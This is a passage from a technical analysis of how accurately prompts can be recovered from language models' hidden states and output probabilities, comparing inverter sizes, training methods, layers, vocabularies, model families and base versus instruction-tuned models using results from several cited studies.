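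This measure distinguished cases where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3) than on real ones (93.7), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's upper two layers also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths, 96 and 115 kilobits, kept the same order.

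Description length is easy to measure for inversion by training the inverter on growing amounts of data and adding up its losses on the text that comes next. Control tasks are less suitable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the probe and got 74.48 percent on random tags, about 20 points below its result on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. A random tag depends on the word's identity, which hidden states encode, so they may contribute to that success too.

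Random tags for words are no use as a control for an inverter, because its task is to identify the words. Shuffling works better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among hidden states from the same position, so that a control probe can learn only what the position reveals. An inversion study can similarly swap hidden states among prompts of the same length and source. Whatever the inverter still recovers then comes from its knowledge of language and of that kind of text.

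### Different inverters on the same hidden states

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026), from the research group behind *Rep2Text*, shows how much the inverter can matter. The experiment used last-token states from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for texts of up to 64 tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, news, scientific papers and chat messages. As in *Rep2Text*, an adapter passed each state to a language model, here as 64 vectors. The researchers trained the adapter together with low-rank updates to the language model, on about 166,000 texts.

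Instead of counting matching words, they asked two questions about each text, one about its gist and one about a detail. Another model, Qwen3-32B, answered from the reconstruction alone. The same model then graded the answers against the original text. The overall score is the average for the two questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Inverter's language model | After training to reconstruct text | After one round of preference training | After four rounds |
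|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.348 | 0.409 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |

The hidden states are the same in every cell, but the score rises by 0.110 from the smallest inverter to the largest. A gap of that size between two target models could therefore come entirely from their inverters. Inverter size is a more likely explanation for the rise than similarity to the target model. The 8B inverter is a copy of the target and may already process these states well, but Zhao and colleagues also tried Mistral-Small-24B, which comes from a different family, and it scored higher still. The two families also differ in their pretraining, which may have affected the scores.

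Preference training made a bigger difference. For each training text, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight reconstructions, scored them, and trained the inverter to favour the best over the worst. The score weighted the gist and detail grades at 35 percent each and the overlap in names and numbers at 30 percent. Four rounds of this training raised the 4B inverter from 0.389 to 0.624, slightly ahead of the 8B inverter.

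The inverter's gain from preference training came from contrasting winning reconstructions with losing ones, rather than from seeing better examples. When Qwen3-4B was trained to read its own states, fine-tuning on the winning reconstructions alone barely moved the gist score, from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of preference training with the same reward raised it to 0.334.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better reading of the hidden state. Qwen3-32B answered the questions and graded the answers both in the evaluation and when producing the training rewards, so the inverter was trained on the same procedure used to test it. The instructions also told the answering model always to give its best guess. The grader received the short answer but not the reconstruction, so a reconstruction could contain several wrong facts without lowering the score if the answering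 model picked out the right one. The outputs did become longer. For the 4B inverter, the average rose from 29 words to 48, and the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5 to 36.6 percent. The overlap in names and numbers, which a simple rule measures without a judge, gradually fell over the rounds.

There is also evidence that part of the gain is real. On 2,000 answers, Qwen3-32B's grades correlated at about 0.88 with those from GPT-4.1-mini and from Llama-3.3-70B, so its grading is not unusual. This evidence is not conclusive, because the three graders could share a weakness and all graded the same finished answers.

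A test on one-sentence summaries of clinical notes is more informative. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers about the patient's complaint, and fixed rules checked the age and sex. The test also has a floor, which is the score of the answering model when it sees no reconstruction at all:

| Question | Before preference training | After four rounds | No reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
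| Age, within two years | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Sex | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The 8B inverter got better at recovering the patient's complaint, according to a grader not used in its training. But its reconstructions became useless for telling the patient's sex, which its earlier reconstructions from the same states had revealed 96 percent of the time. Someone who had only the later inverter might have concluded that the model doesn't keep the patient's sex in its last-token state.

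The main comparison has no such floor. The answering model always guesses, so an unknown part of the smallest inverter's score of 0.348 must be what the answering model would get with no reconstruction to read.

### When a larger inverter made no difference

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues found that inverter size had almost no effect. They compared Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.1-8B as the inverter, the model that writes out the text, using layer 10 states for 16-token Wikipedia passages. They measured overlap in single tokens with ROUGE-1 and in token pairs with ROUGE-2, and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the reconstruction kept the names and the topic.

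| Target model | Inverter's language model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 3B | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 8B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 test passages and the reported spread of scores, each average has a standard error of a little under 0.01, so the differences of 0.02 are close to noise. However, the 8B model recovers names slightly better for both targets.

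Several things could explain why size mattered in one study and not in the other. The most likely is that *Rep2Text* froze the language model and trained only the adapter. Only the adapter reads the hidden state, and its design was the same in both cases, so a larger language model can write better but can't learn to read the state better. When Zhao and colleagues also trained the language model in a separate test, recovery improved only slightly, even with 960,000 additional training sequences. That counts somewhat against this explanation, but they ran the test with only one size of inverter.

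The length of the text probably matters too, because a larger model has less room to fill gaps with its better knowledge of language in 16 tokens than in 64. The range of sizes was also narrower (3B to 8B instead of 0.6B to 8B), both models came from the Llama family, and the layer was different. The type of score is a less convincing explanation. Word overlap might miss an improvement in meaning, but the judged scores for names and topics hardly moved either.

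Other choices in the inverter's design can outweigh size. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) inverted last-token states from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two inverters. The 8B Llama model reached a BLEU of 6.47, and the much smaller T5-base reached 13.34. T5 processes its whole input in both directions before it writes anything, which may suit the task. Receiving the state in place of a single token may also have limited the Llama inverter, since in *Rep2Text* recovery improved as the adapter turned the state into more vectors, up to the number of tokens in the text. A Llama inverter given the states at all positions reached a BLEU of 95.46, so the lower score doesn't show that an 8B model is bad at inversion in general.

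### Guessing from knowledge of language

Inverters fill gaps with plausible text, and some of it happens to be correct. One of the longer passages in *Rep2Text* describes the film *Rush Hour 2*. The reconstruction gives the correct year, director, writer and star, and scores a ROUGE-1 of 0.84. It also calls the film the sequel to "the 1998 film Rush Hour", a correct date that isn't in the original passage. Either the target model had learned the date and encoded it in the hidden state, or the inverter had learned it and added it. Either model could also have supplied the director and the writer, since the title is enough to identify them.

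Li and colleagues studied this problem in verbalizers, which are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. They gave a language model questions from earlier tests of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses, along with the input text but no hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, a trained verbalizer with access to the states at all positions. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input text.

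An inverter is supposed to read the input text, so that result doesn't count against inversion, but their next experiment does. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with the people's names. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people. LIT named the right country for 72 percent of the people in the first version and 3 percent in the second. The target models had learned both sets of biographies in the same way, so the verbalizer had mostly been guessing the country from the name.

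In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target model, on biographies of people with made-up names and attributes. The verbalizer then answered between 12 and 45 percent of the questions correctly from the target model's states. It took the person's name from the state and recalled the attributes from its own training.

An inverter can guess parts of a prompt from patterns in its own training data, and fine-tuning increases the risk of mistaking these guesses for information recovered from the hidden states. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and a researcher trains the inverter on similar ones, the inverter will learn the company's standard phrases. Recovery may then rise even if the hidden states are no easier to decode.

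The term H_V(X | ∅) in the definition of usable information measures this guessing. A researcher can estimate it by training the same inverter with the hidden state replaced by a constant. The difference between the two losses is the number of bits the state contributed. This difference can also be computed for a single prompt, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for one example. That happens when the inverter would have given the true text a higher probability by ignoring its input.

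Subtracting the floor can change which inverter looks better. Suppose a small inverter has a loss of 60 bits per prompt without the state and 30 bits with it, and a large one has 45 bits without it and 20 with it. The large inverter reconstructs the text better, but only because its loss was already 15 bits lower without the state. The state reduced its loss by 25 bits, compared with 30 for the small one.

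Prompts with unpredictable content are a useful supplement. If a researcher picks the surname in each test prompt at random from a list of 1,000, an inverter that can't recover it from the hidden state will get it right in about one prompt in 1,000, however large the inverter is. An accuracy of 10% would be clear evidence that the inverter is using information about the surname in the state.

### An experiment that would isolate the hidden states

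To test whether instruction tuning makes prompts harder to recover, a researcher would need to hold everything else constant and rule out other explanations for the result.

1. **Use a base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it.** Inverters for both can then have the same architecture.
2. **Give both models identical token sequences,** and take the states from the same layer and position. If chat markers are of interest, both models should receive them in one condition and neither in another.
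3. **Train a new inverter for each model.** An inverter trained on the base model and then applied to the other would measure how far the states have moved, which is a different question. Both inverters need the same search over learning rates, and the researcher should first rescale the states so that a difference in their length doesn't make one inverter harder to train.
4. **Repeat the training with several random seeds.** In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the gain in the gist score from one round of preference training averaged 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. A gap of 0.02 between two single runs would mean little.
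5. **Vary the size of the inverter and the amount of training data.** Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information converge as the data grow, provided that the family of inverters isn't too complex. For networks with billions of parameters their bound is probably too loose to say how much data is enough, so the researcher has to look at whether the curve has levelled off.
6. **Measure the floor** with a constant in place of the state, and again with states shuffled among prompts of the same length and source.
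7. **Check with a search** whether the states still identify the prompts.

With identical prompts and the same family of inverters, the floor H_V(X | ∅) is the same for both models. It cancels in the difference between their usable information, so the difference in loss is enough to compare them. The floor is still useful for judging whether that difference is a large or small part of what the states contribute. It doesn't cancel for BLEU or judged answers, or when the models receive different prompts.

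If the states at all positions are available, a token-by-token search that succeeds on both models shows that neither has lost the prompt. If only the last-token state is available, the researcher can do a partial check by running the target model on every prompt that differs from the true one in a single token. For a 16-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about two million prompts. The researcher can then see whether any of them produces a state as close to the observed one as the true prompt does. This tests the most likely kind of confusion, such as one surname for another, but doesn't rule out a match with a completely different text.

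The possible results would then have fairly clear readings:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gap closes as the inverters get larger and see more data | Both models keep the text, but it takes more effort to read from one |
| The gap remains, but the search identifies the prompts from both models | Both models keep the text, but one holds it in a form that these inverters can't read |
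| The gap remains, and the search finds several prompts that fit one model's states equally well | That model has lost information at the precision used |
| The gap appears only when the models receive different chat markers | The input causes the gap |

The experiment is feasible. Zhao and colleagues report that training one inverter of up to 8 billion parameters takes about 12 GPU-hours. Two target models, three inverter sizes, three amounts of data and five seeds make 90 runs, which would take at most 1,080 GPU-hours before tuning and controls, compared with about 2,900 for their project.

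## The size of the model being inverted

Larger language models usually have wider hidden states and more layers, and newer families often have larger vocabularies too. Width is the main reason to expect text to be easier to recover from larger models. Dong and colleagues recovered more of their test prompts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one, and suggested that the larger model's states, which are twice as wide, may retain more information. Larger models also predict text better, which may require them to retain more details of the prompt.

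Greater depth and a larger vocabulary, by contrast, make recovery harder. With more layers, a state has gone through more processing that serves the prediction, and a search has to work back through all of it. A larger vocabulary leaves more candidates for every position. Dong and colleagues also list width as an obstacle, because it gives some searches more numbers to adjust.

### How much room a state has

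Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a 16-token prompt takes at most 271 bits. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each is 65,536 bits, about 240 times as many as the prompt takes.

The prompt can't use all of that space, because the last bits of each number are mostly rounding error and the state also has to hold whatever the model needs for its prediction. But the 271 bits of a 16-token prompt, spread over 4,096 numbers, come to only 0.066 bits per number. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a number can carry ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Carrying 0.066 bits requires an S/N of about 0.1, so with an ideal code the prompt could be recovered even if the noise were ten times as powerful as the signal. Language models don't learn an ideal code for their prompts, but the calculation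 shows that a 16-token prompt is far too small to fill the state.

When the observer has only the last-token state, that state's capacity limits how much of a very long prompt can be recovered. The limit for Llama-3.1-8B is about 3,900 random tokens, and it would rise to about 7,700 if the states were twice as wide. But Dong and colleagues gave their search the states at all positions, which removes this limit, so the capacity of the 8B model's states can't explain why they recovered more from the 70B model.

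Width could still make the information easier to read. Suppose that a model gave every token in the vocabulary a random direction of length 1 and represented a prompt by adding up the directions of its 16 tokens. A simple inverter could score each token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its direction with this sum. Tokens in the prompt would score about 1 and all others about 0. Random directions are never exactly perpendicular, though, so each score has an error with a standard deviation of about √(16/D), where D is the width. With 128,000 tokens, some wrong ones get high scores by chance:

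| Width | Standard deviation of the error | Typical highest score of a wrong token | Typical lowest score of a right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 8,192 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

At a width of 768, the correct tokens barely stand out, and a prompt of 24 tokens would already cause mistakes. At 4,096 they stand out clearly, and doubling that width adds little. This suggests that extra width helps a simple inverter mainly when the states are narrow relative to the length of the prompt. However, this toy model leaves out word order, and real hidden states aren't sums of random directions.

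### What depth does

Comparing layers of the same model is a good way to test the effect of depth, because size, vocabulary and training data stay constant. Dong and colleagues tried to recover 479 short instructions from the hidden states of Llama 2 Chat 7B, which has 32 layers. Token Basis Selection, their search method for deep layers, reached a token F1 of 82.6 at layer 8, 69.1 at layer 16, 75.3 at layer 24 and 56.0 at layer 32. The last layer was the hardest, but layer 16 was harder than layer 24. The search stopped improving after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 and about 30,000 at layer 24.

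This looks more like a problem with the search than a loss of information. Dong and colleagues' simpler method, which adjusts the input embeddings directly, had a token F1 of 87.9 at layer 8 but only 7.6 at layer 16, where it was tested on a subset of 200 prompts. Token Basis Selection could still recover most tokens from layer 16. The simpler method's gradients had already reached a magnitude of about 10¹² at layer 8.

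Depth can even help trained inverters, which don't have to work back through the target model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues trained inverters on six layers each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B. Recovery of the gist and the details generally improved from the early layers to the late ones, though for some kinds of text it levelled off in the middle layers. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues measured the wording as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, sentence structure was easiest to recover at layer 10 and names at layer 15, while the topic was about equally recoverable from layers 10 to 20. The effect of depth therefore depends on whether the observer uses a search or a trained inverter, and on whether the score measures wording or meaning.

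Models with different numbers of layers are hard to compare layer by layer. Layer 10 is 36 percent of the way through a 28-layer model but 13 percent of the way through an 80-layer one. Comparing layers at the same percentage may not be right either, because nobody has shown that models of different depths do the same processing at the same relative depth. It would be safer to test several layers of each model and compare the best results.

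### Vocabulary and the cost of a search

The running time of SIPIT, the token-by-token search of Nikolaou and colleagues, is roughly the number of positions times the number of tokens tried per position times the time per trial. Vocabulary size mainly affects the number of trials. If SIPIT tried tokens in random order, it would need about 16,000 trials per position on average for Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 64,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. Gradients reduce this to about 64 and 256 trials, still a fourfold difference. The two models have similar numbers of parameters and equally wide states, so a trial should take about as long in both. Vocabulary size therefore accounts for most of the almost fivefold gap in running time.

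Each of SIPIT's trials takes longer on a model with more parameters. If a larger model had the same vocabulary and equally informative gradients, SIPIT would try just as many tokens, so the search would take longer but be no less likely to succeed. Dong and colleagues report that their attack was seven times slower on the 70B model than on the smaller one and used ten times as much memory.

In other searches, the number of values to adjust grows with the vocabulary or with the model's width. SODA, Skapars and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts from logits, adjusts a score for every vocabulary token at every position, like the first approach that Dong and colleagues tried. For ten tokens, this means about 500,000 scores with GPT-2's vocabulary and 1.5 million with that of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The number of coefficients that Token Basis Selection adjusts depends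 on the model's width, not on its vocabulary, with 8,192 per position for the 70B model and 4,096 for the 8B.

### Different sizes within a family

Morris and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2 in 2023. For each size, they trained a T5 inverter with 60 million parameters on the next-token probabilities for one million prompts of up to 16 tokens:

| Parameters in GPT-2 | BLEU | Token F1 |
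|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 38.5 | 60.1 |
| 355 million | 38.4 | 59.8 |
| 774 million | 39.4 | 60.2 |
| 1,558 million | 39.2 | 60.0 |

This is a well-controlled comparison. OpenAI trained the four models on the same collection of web pages. They also share a vocabulary, so the inverter always receives the same number of probabilities, and its design doesn't have to change with the width of the hidden states. From the smallest model to the largest, the width rises from 768 to 1,600 and the number of layers from 12 to 48, but BLEU stays within one point. Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on image classifiers, in which additional layers made images harder to reconstruct.

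Each BLEU score has a standard error of 1.5, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of two or three points between models. The small inverter, with 60 million parameters, may also have hidden a difference. Larger inverters raised BLEU for the smallest GPT-2 to as much as 47.8, so the small one was failing to use a lot of the available information. If it limited the scores of all four models, those scores would have been similar even if the larger models made more information available.

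Skapars and colleagues tested two of the same models with SODA, which doesn't have this limitation because it uses no trained inverter. They drew 1,000 random token sequences of each length from one to ten, gave SODA all the logits for the next token, and let it run for up to 100,000 steps. The exact match rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 9 tokens | Average, 1 to 10 tokens |
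|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 4 | 768 | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 34.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 1.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 1,600 | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 2.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 2,048 | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 42.7 |

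The largest GPT-2 model has over ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but their averages are almost identical. This agrees with the result of Morris and colleagues, who also found no effect of size in this family. The two results come from very different tools, one trained on ordinary prompts and the other searching for random strings.

Skapars and colleagues conclude that size is a weak predictor of success. This holds across their table as a whole, but at five tokens the 3B Qwen model is clearly harder to invert than the 0.5B. The exact match rate falls from 67.4 percent for the smaller model to 42.4 percent for the larger, and the error margins are only about three points at most. The additional layers could be responsible, but so could the search settings. Skapars and colleagues tuned SODA separately for each model and chose a learning rate ten times as high for the 3B model.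 They did most of this tuning with runs of only 1,000 steps, and the best settings for a short run may not be the best for 100,000. With two tokens, a much easier search, SODA recovered text more often from the 3B model than from the 0.5B, by 99.6 to 96.2 percent.

A failed search also doesn't mean that the logits fit several prompts. In separate tests on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, whenever SODA found an input that reproduced the full logits, that input was the original prompt. In the failed searches, it found no matching input. If the same holds for Qwen2.5-3B, the low exact match rate means the search got stuck more often, not that the model had discarded more of the prompt.

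The results are less clear about vocabulary size, which Skapars and colleagues consider more important than parameter count. Only the Qwen models have the larger vocabulary, and they also differ from GPT-2 in architecture and training data. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, since a random token from a larger vocabulary takes more bits to identify. Five Qwen tokens hold as much information as 5.5 GPT-2 tokens. GPT-2 XL's exact match rate at 5.5 tokens would be about 82 percent, judging by its results for five and six tokens. The Qwen models reach only 67 and 42 percent at five tokens, so most of the gap remains. Vocabulary size also can't explain why SODA did so much better on TinyStories-33M than on GPT-2 Small, which has the same vocabulary and width. TinyStories-33M has fewer layers and was trained on a much narrower range of text.

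Tests on random tokens may also miss an advantage of larger models. For TinyStories-33M, average exact match rose from 79.5 percent on random tokens to 87.6 percent on Reddit comments and 95.7 percent on children's stories. Skapars and colleagues suspect that a model's logits contain more information about text like its training data. Larger models usually train on more varied text, so more real prompts would resemble their training data.

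Dong and colleagues provide the comparison with the largest model. They used Token Basis Selection on long prompts from people seeking mental health advice, with these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Model | Basis for the embeddings | Learning rate | Token F1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | unbiased | 0.0005 | 88.3 | 5.2 |
| 8B | unbiased | 0.0005 | 78.5 | 2.0 |
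| 8B | unbiased | 0.0001 | 90.6 | 0.8 |
| 8B | singular vectors | 0.0005 | 95.0 | 0.6 |

With the same settings, the larger model scores almost ten points higher, but the standard error of this difference is about 5.5, so it could be due to chance. The 70B model's large standard error suggests that it was tested on very few prompts, about four if its scores varied as much from prompt to prompt as the 8B model's. The settings also matter as much as the model. A lower learning rate alone puts the 8B model ahead, and another choice of base vectors raises its score to 95.0. The 70B model might improve with other settings too, so the table doesn't show which model is easier to invert at its best. The two models share a vocabulary, but they come from different Llama releases with different post-training, and the 70B model has 80 layers while the 8B model has 32.

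Dong and colleagues also trained T5 inverters on about 9,500 general prompts and tested them on the mental health prompts. For the 70B model, token F1 was 55.6 when they cut the training texts to 256 tokens, 90.8 at 512 and 88.7 at 1,024. They report recovering more tokens from this model than from the smaller ones. But the best length for the smaller models was 256, and using it for every model would have made the 70B model look far harder to invert than it is.

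### Different families

Differences between families can be larger than differences in size. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao and colleagues ran their test with layer 10 states and 16-token passages on four target models. With Llama-3.1-8B as the inverter's language model, they got these scores:

| Target model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
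| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 3,072 | 128,000 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,000 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 32,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 3,072 | 256,000 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The larger Llama model scores higher than the smaller one on every measure, but only by 0.02 to 0.04. This is some evidence that size helps slightly, but the two models differ in more than size. Meta made the 3B model partly by pruning the 8B model and training the result to imitate larger models. Layer 10 is also slightly deeper in the 3B model, relative to its total number of layers. Zhao and colleagues chose this layer without testing the others in each target, and Llama-3.1-8B is the only target for which their results show that it's close to the best layer.

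Mistral-7B is about the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, with equally wide states and the same number of layers, but its ROUGE-1 is 0.04 higher, twice the gap between the two Llama models. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral's states hold richer information and leak more of it. Mistral's smaller vocabulary could also explain the difference. If each model's own tokenizer cut the passages, 16 Mistral tokens would usually cover fewer words than 16 Llama tokens, which would make the task easier. The ranking of model families also depends on the score. Gemma comes second on ROUGE-1 but well behind the others on names and topic.

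The adapter also differs slightly between targets. When the target's states are as wide as the inverter's embeddings, the adapter has a path that passes the state through unchanged. Otherwise it has to learn a projection. With the 8B inverter, this difference favours Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B. With a 3B inverter, whose embeddings are 3,072 numbers wide, it favours Llama-3.2-3B instead, but Mistral kept the same lead in ROUGE-1, so the difference in adapters doesn't explain that lead.

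Dong and colleagues recovered text more accurately from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although Qwen's narrower states (3,584 numbers instead of 4,096) and larger vocabulary would both suggest the opposite. Token Basis Selection recovered long coding prompts from Qwen's middle layer with a token F1 of 98.9, and 12.9 percent of them without any error. For Llama, the best token F1 on two collections of coding prompts was 92.1 and 94.5, and no prompt was recovered perfectly. The sets of test prompts weren't identical, but SODA's results point the other way, with the Qwen models the hardest to invert. SODA had only the logits after the last token, however, while Token Basis Selection had a middle-layer state for every token.

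Dong and colleagues suspect the cause is that Qwen's attention layers, unlike Llama's, add learned constants to the vectors that determine where attention goes and what it passes on. They haven't tested this, because it would require training a version of Llama with these constants. The models also differ in training data and depth.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues use the same smaller language models to read the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B. The scores are again averages for the gist and detail questions. UAV, in the last row, is a verbalizer, so it answers the questions directly from the state.

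| Reader | 8B target | 24B target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B inverter, supervised training | 0.389 | 0.411 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-4B inverter, one round of preference training | 0.472 | 0.503 | +0.031 |
| Qwen3-4B inverter, best round | 0.624 | 0.638 | +0.014 |
| Qwen3-0.6B inverter, supervised training | 0.348 | 0.325 | −0.023 |
| Qwen3-0.6B inverter, one round of preference training | 0.409 | 0.410 | +0.001 |
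| UAV with Qwen3-4B | 0.439 | 0.433 | −0.006 |

After supervised training, the larger target scores higher with the 4B inverter and lower with the 0.6B one. The 24B model may keep more details of the text but in a form that only the stronger inverter can decode. However, the larger target's deficit with the 0.6B inverter disappears after one round of preference training, and UAV shows no advantage for the larger target even though it also uses a 4B model. Differences of 0.02 to 0.03 between single training runs could easily come from chance or tuning.

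The layers also differ. The 8B results all come from layer 31 of 32. For the 24B model, the 4B inverter read layer 34 of 40, while the 0.6B inverter and UAV read layer 39. The sign of the difference therefore changes with the layer as well as the size of the inverter.

Zhao and colleagues also used each target model to recover text from its own hidden states. After supervised training, the 24B model scored 0.473 and the 8B model 0.458, but the 24B model's inverter was also three times as large. After four rounds of preference training, the 8B model scored higher, at 0.608 compared with 0.587.

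## Base models and instruction-tuned models compared

Morris and colleagues suggest that preference training may remove information from next-token probabilities, based on BLEU scores of 59.2 for Llama 2 7B and 51.7 for Llama 2 Chat. But the results table in their paper lists 58.3 for the chat model, only 0.9 points below the base model.

Nazir and colleagues report both chat scores, attributing 51.7 to the ordinary inverter and 58.3 to a variant that Morris and colleagues optimised for Llama 2 Chat. Neither group explains what the optimisation involved. There is no sign that the base model's inverter was optimised in the same way, since its score is the same in both papers and Nazir and colleagues list no optimised variant for it. Most likely, Morris and colleagues improved the chat inverter late, updated the table and left the older figure in the text. Their ICLR conference paper still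 has the mismatch. Other figures changed too. Their abstract on the conference website gives an exact match of 23 percent for the 7B model, while the paper gives 27.

The claim about lost information is therefore based on the weaker of two chat inverters. If the optimisation changed training settings, the inverter accounts for 6.6 points of the 7.5-point gap. But the same changes might also have raised the base model's score, which would widen the gap again. If the optimisation changed how the chat model received its prompts, the two chat scores come from different hidden states.

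### A single prediction from Llama 2

Two later papers repeated the comparison. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used the original inverter as a baseline for a new method, and Nazir and colleagues trained one on compressed probabilities. With a single output step, the BLEU scores on general instructions were as follows:

| Inverter | Base | Chat | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
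|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 59.2 | 51.7 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| Original design, optimised for the chat model only | 59.2 | 58.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Original design, as a baseline in 2024 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Compressed probabilities | 59.3 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The standard errors are calculated as if the two scores in each row were independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty if both models received the same test prompts. The base model scores higher in every comparison, so it probably does have a small advantage. The size of that advantage is much less certain, because the gap between the same two models ranges from 1 to 7.5 points.

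The optimised inverter made a bigger difference on prompts unlike those in its training data. Morris and colleagues tested their inverters on coding requests and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, a set of messages to an AI assistant with a lot of toxic content. On the Anthropic prompts, optimisation raised the score on the chat model from 14.7 to 25.6, compared with 25.1 on the base model. On the coding requests, it raised the chat score from 34.6 to 44.4, compared with 46.2 on the base model.

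Nazir and colleagues' one-step inverter also did badly on the chat model with the Anthropic prompts, scoring 13.6 against 22.8 for the base model. If the optimised inverter worked from the same probabilities, its results show that the text was still recoverable, although the one-step result alone would suggest that preference training had destroyed much of it.

BLEU on the Anthropic prompts also depends heavily on whether the inverter stops at the right length. The prompts average 17.9 tokens, but Morris and colleagues' reconstructions averaged 39.5. At those averages, fewer than half of the reconstructed tokens could match the prompt, even if the reconstruction contained every word of it. An inverter can therefore gain many BLEU points just by learning to produce shorter reconstructions.

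Morris and colleagues also checked whether personal details survive. They inserted countries, names and dates from two collections of biographies into prompts and counted how often the inverter reproduced them exactly. With details from the first collection, the results were:

| Detail | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| Nationality | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Month | 15.0% | 15.8% |
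| First name | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| Last name | 1.4% | 1.8% |

With the second collection, the only large difference was for months (17.7 percent for the base model and 7.7 percent for the chat model). One difference of about 2.4 standard errors isn't surprising among a dozen or so comparisons, so these results provide little evidence that preference training hides personal details. The inverters mostly failed to recover names from either model.

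### Can preference training remove information from the probabilities?

Preference training often concentrates a model's predictions on fewer tokens, but this concentration alone doesn't destroy information about the prompt.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens and the logits after some prompt are 3, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If further training doubles every logit, the probabilities become 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The first token now has almost all the probability, but no information has been lost. Its log-probability exceeded the other two by 2 and 3 before the doubling and exceeds them by 4 and 6 afterwards, so halving the new differences gives back the original ones.

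An inverter trained on the original probabilities would still recover text less accurately from the sharper ones. Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they lowered the sampling temperature of the base Llama 2, which multiplies all the logits by the same factor. Recovery got worse, but they had trained the inverter at the normal temperature, so the drop may reflect unfamiliar input as much as lost information.

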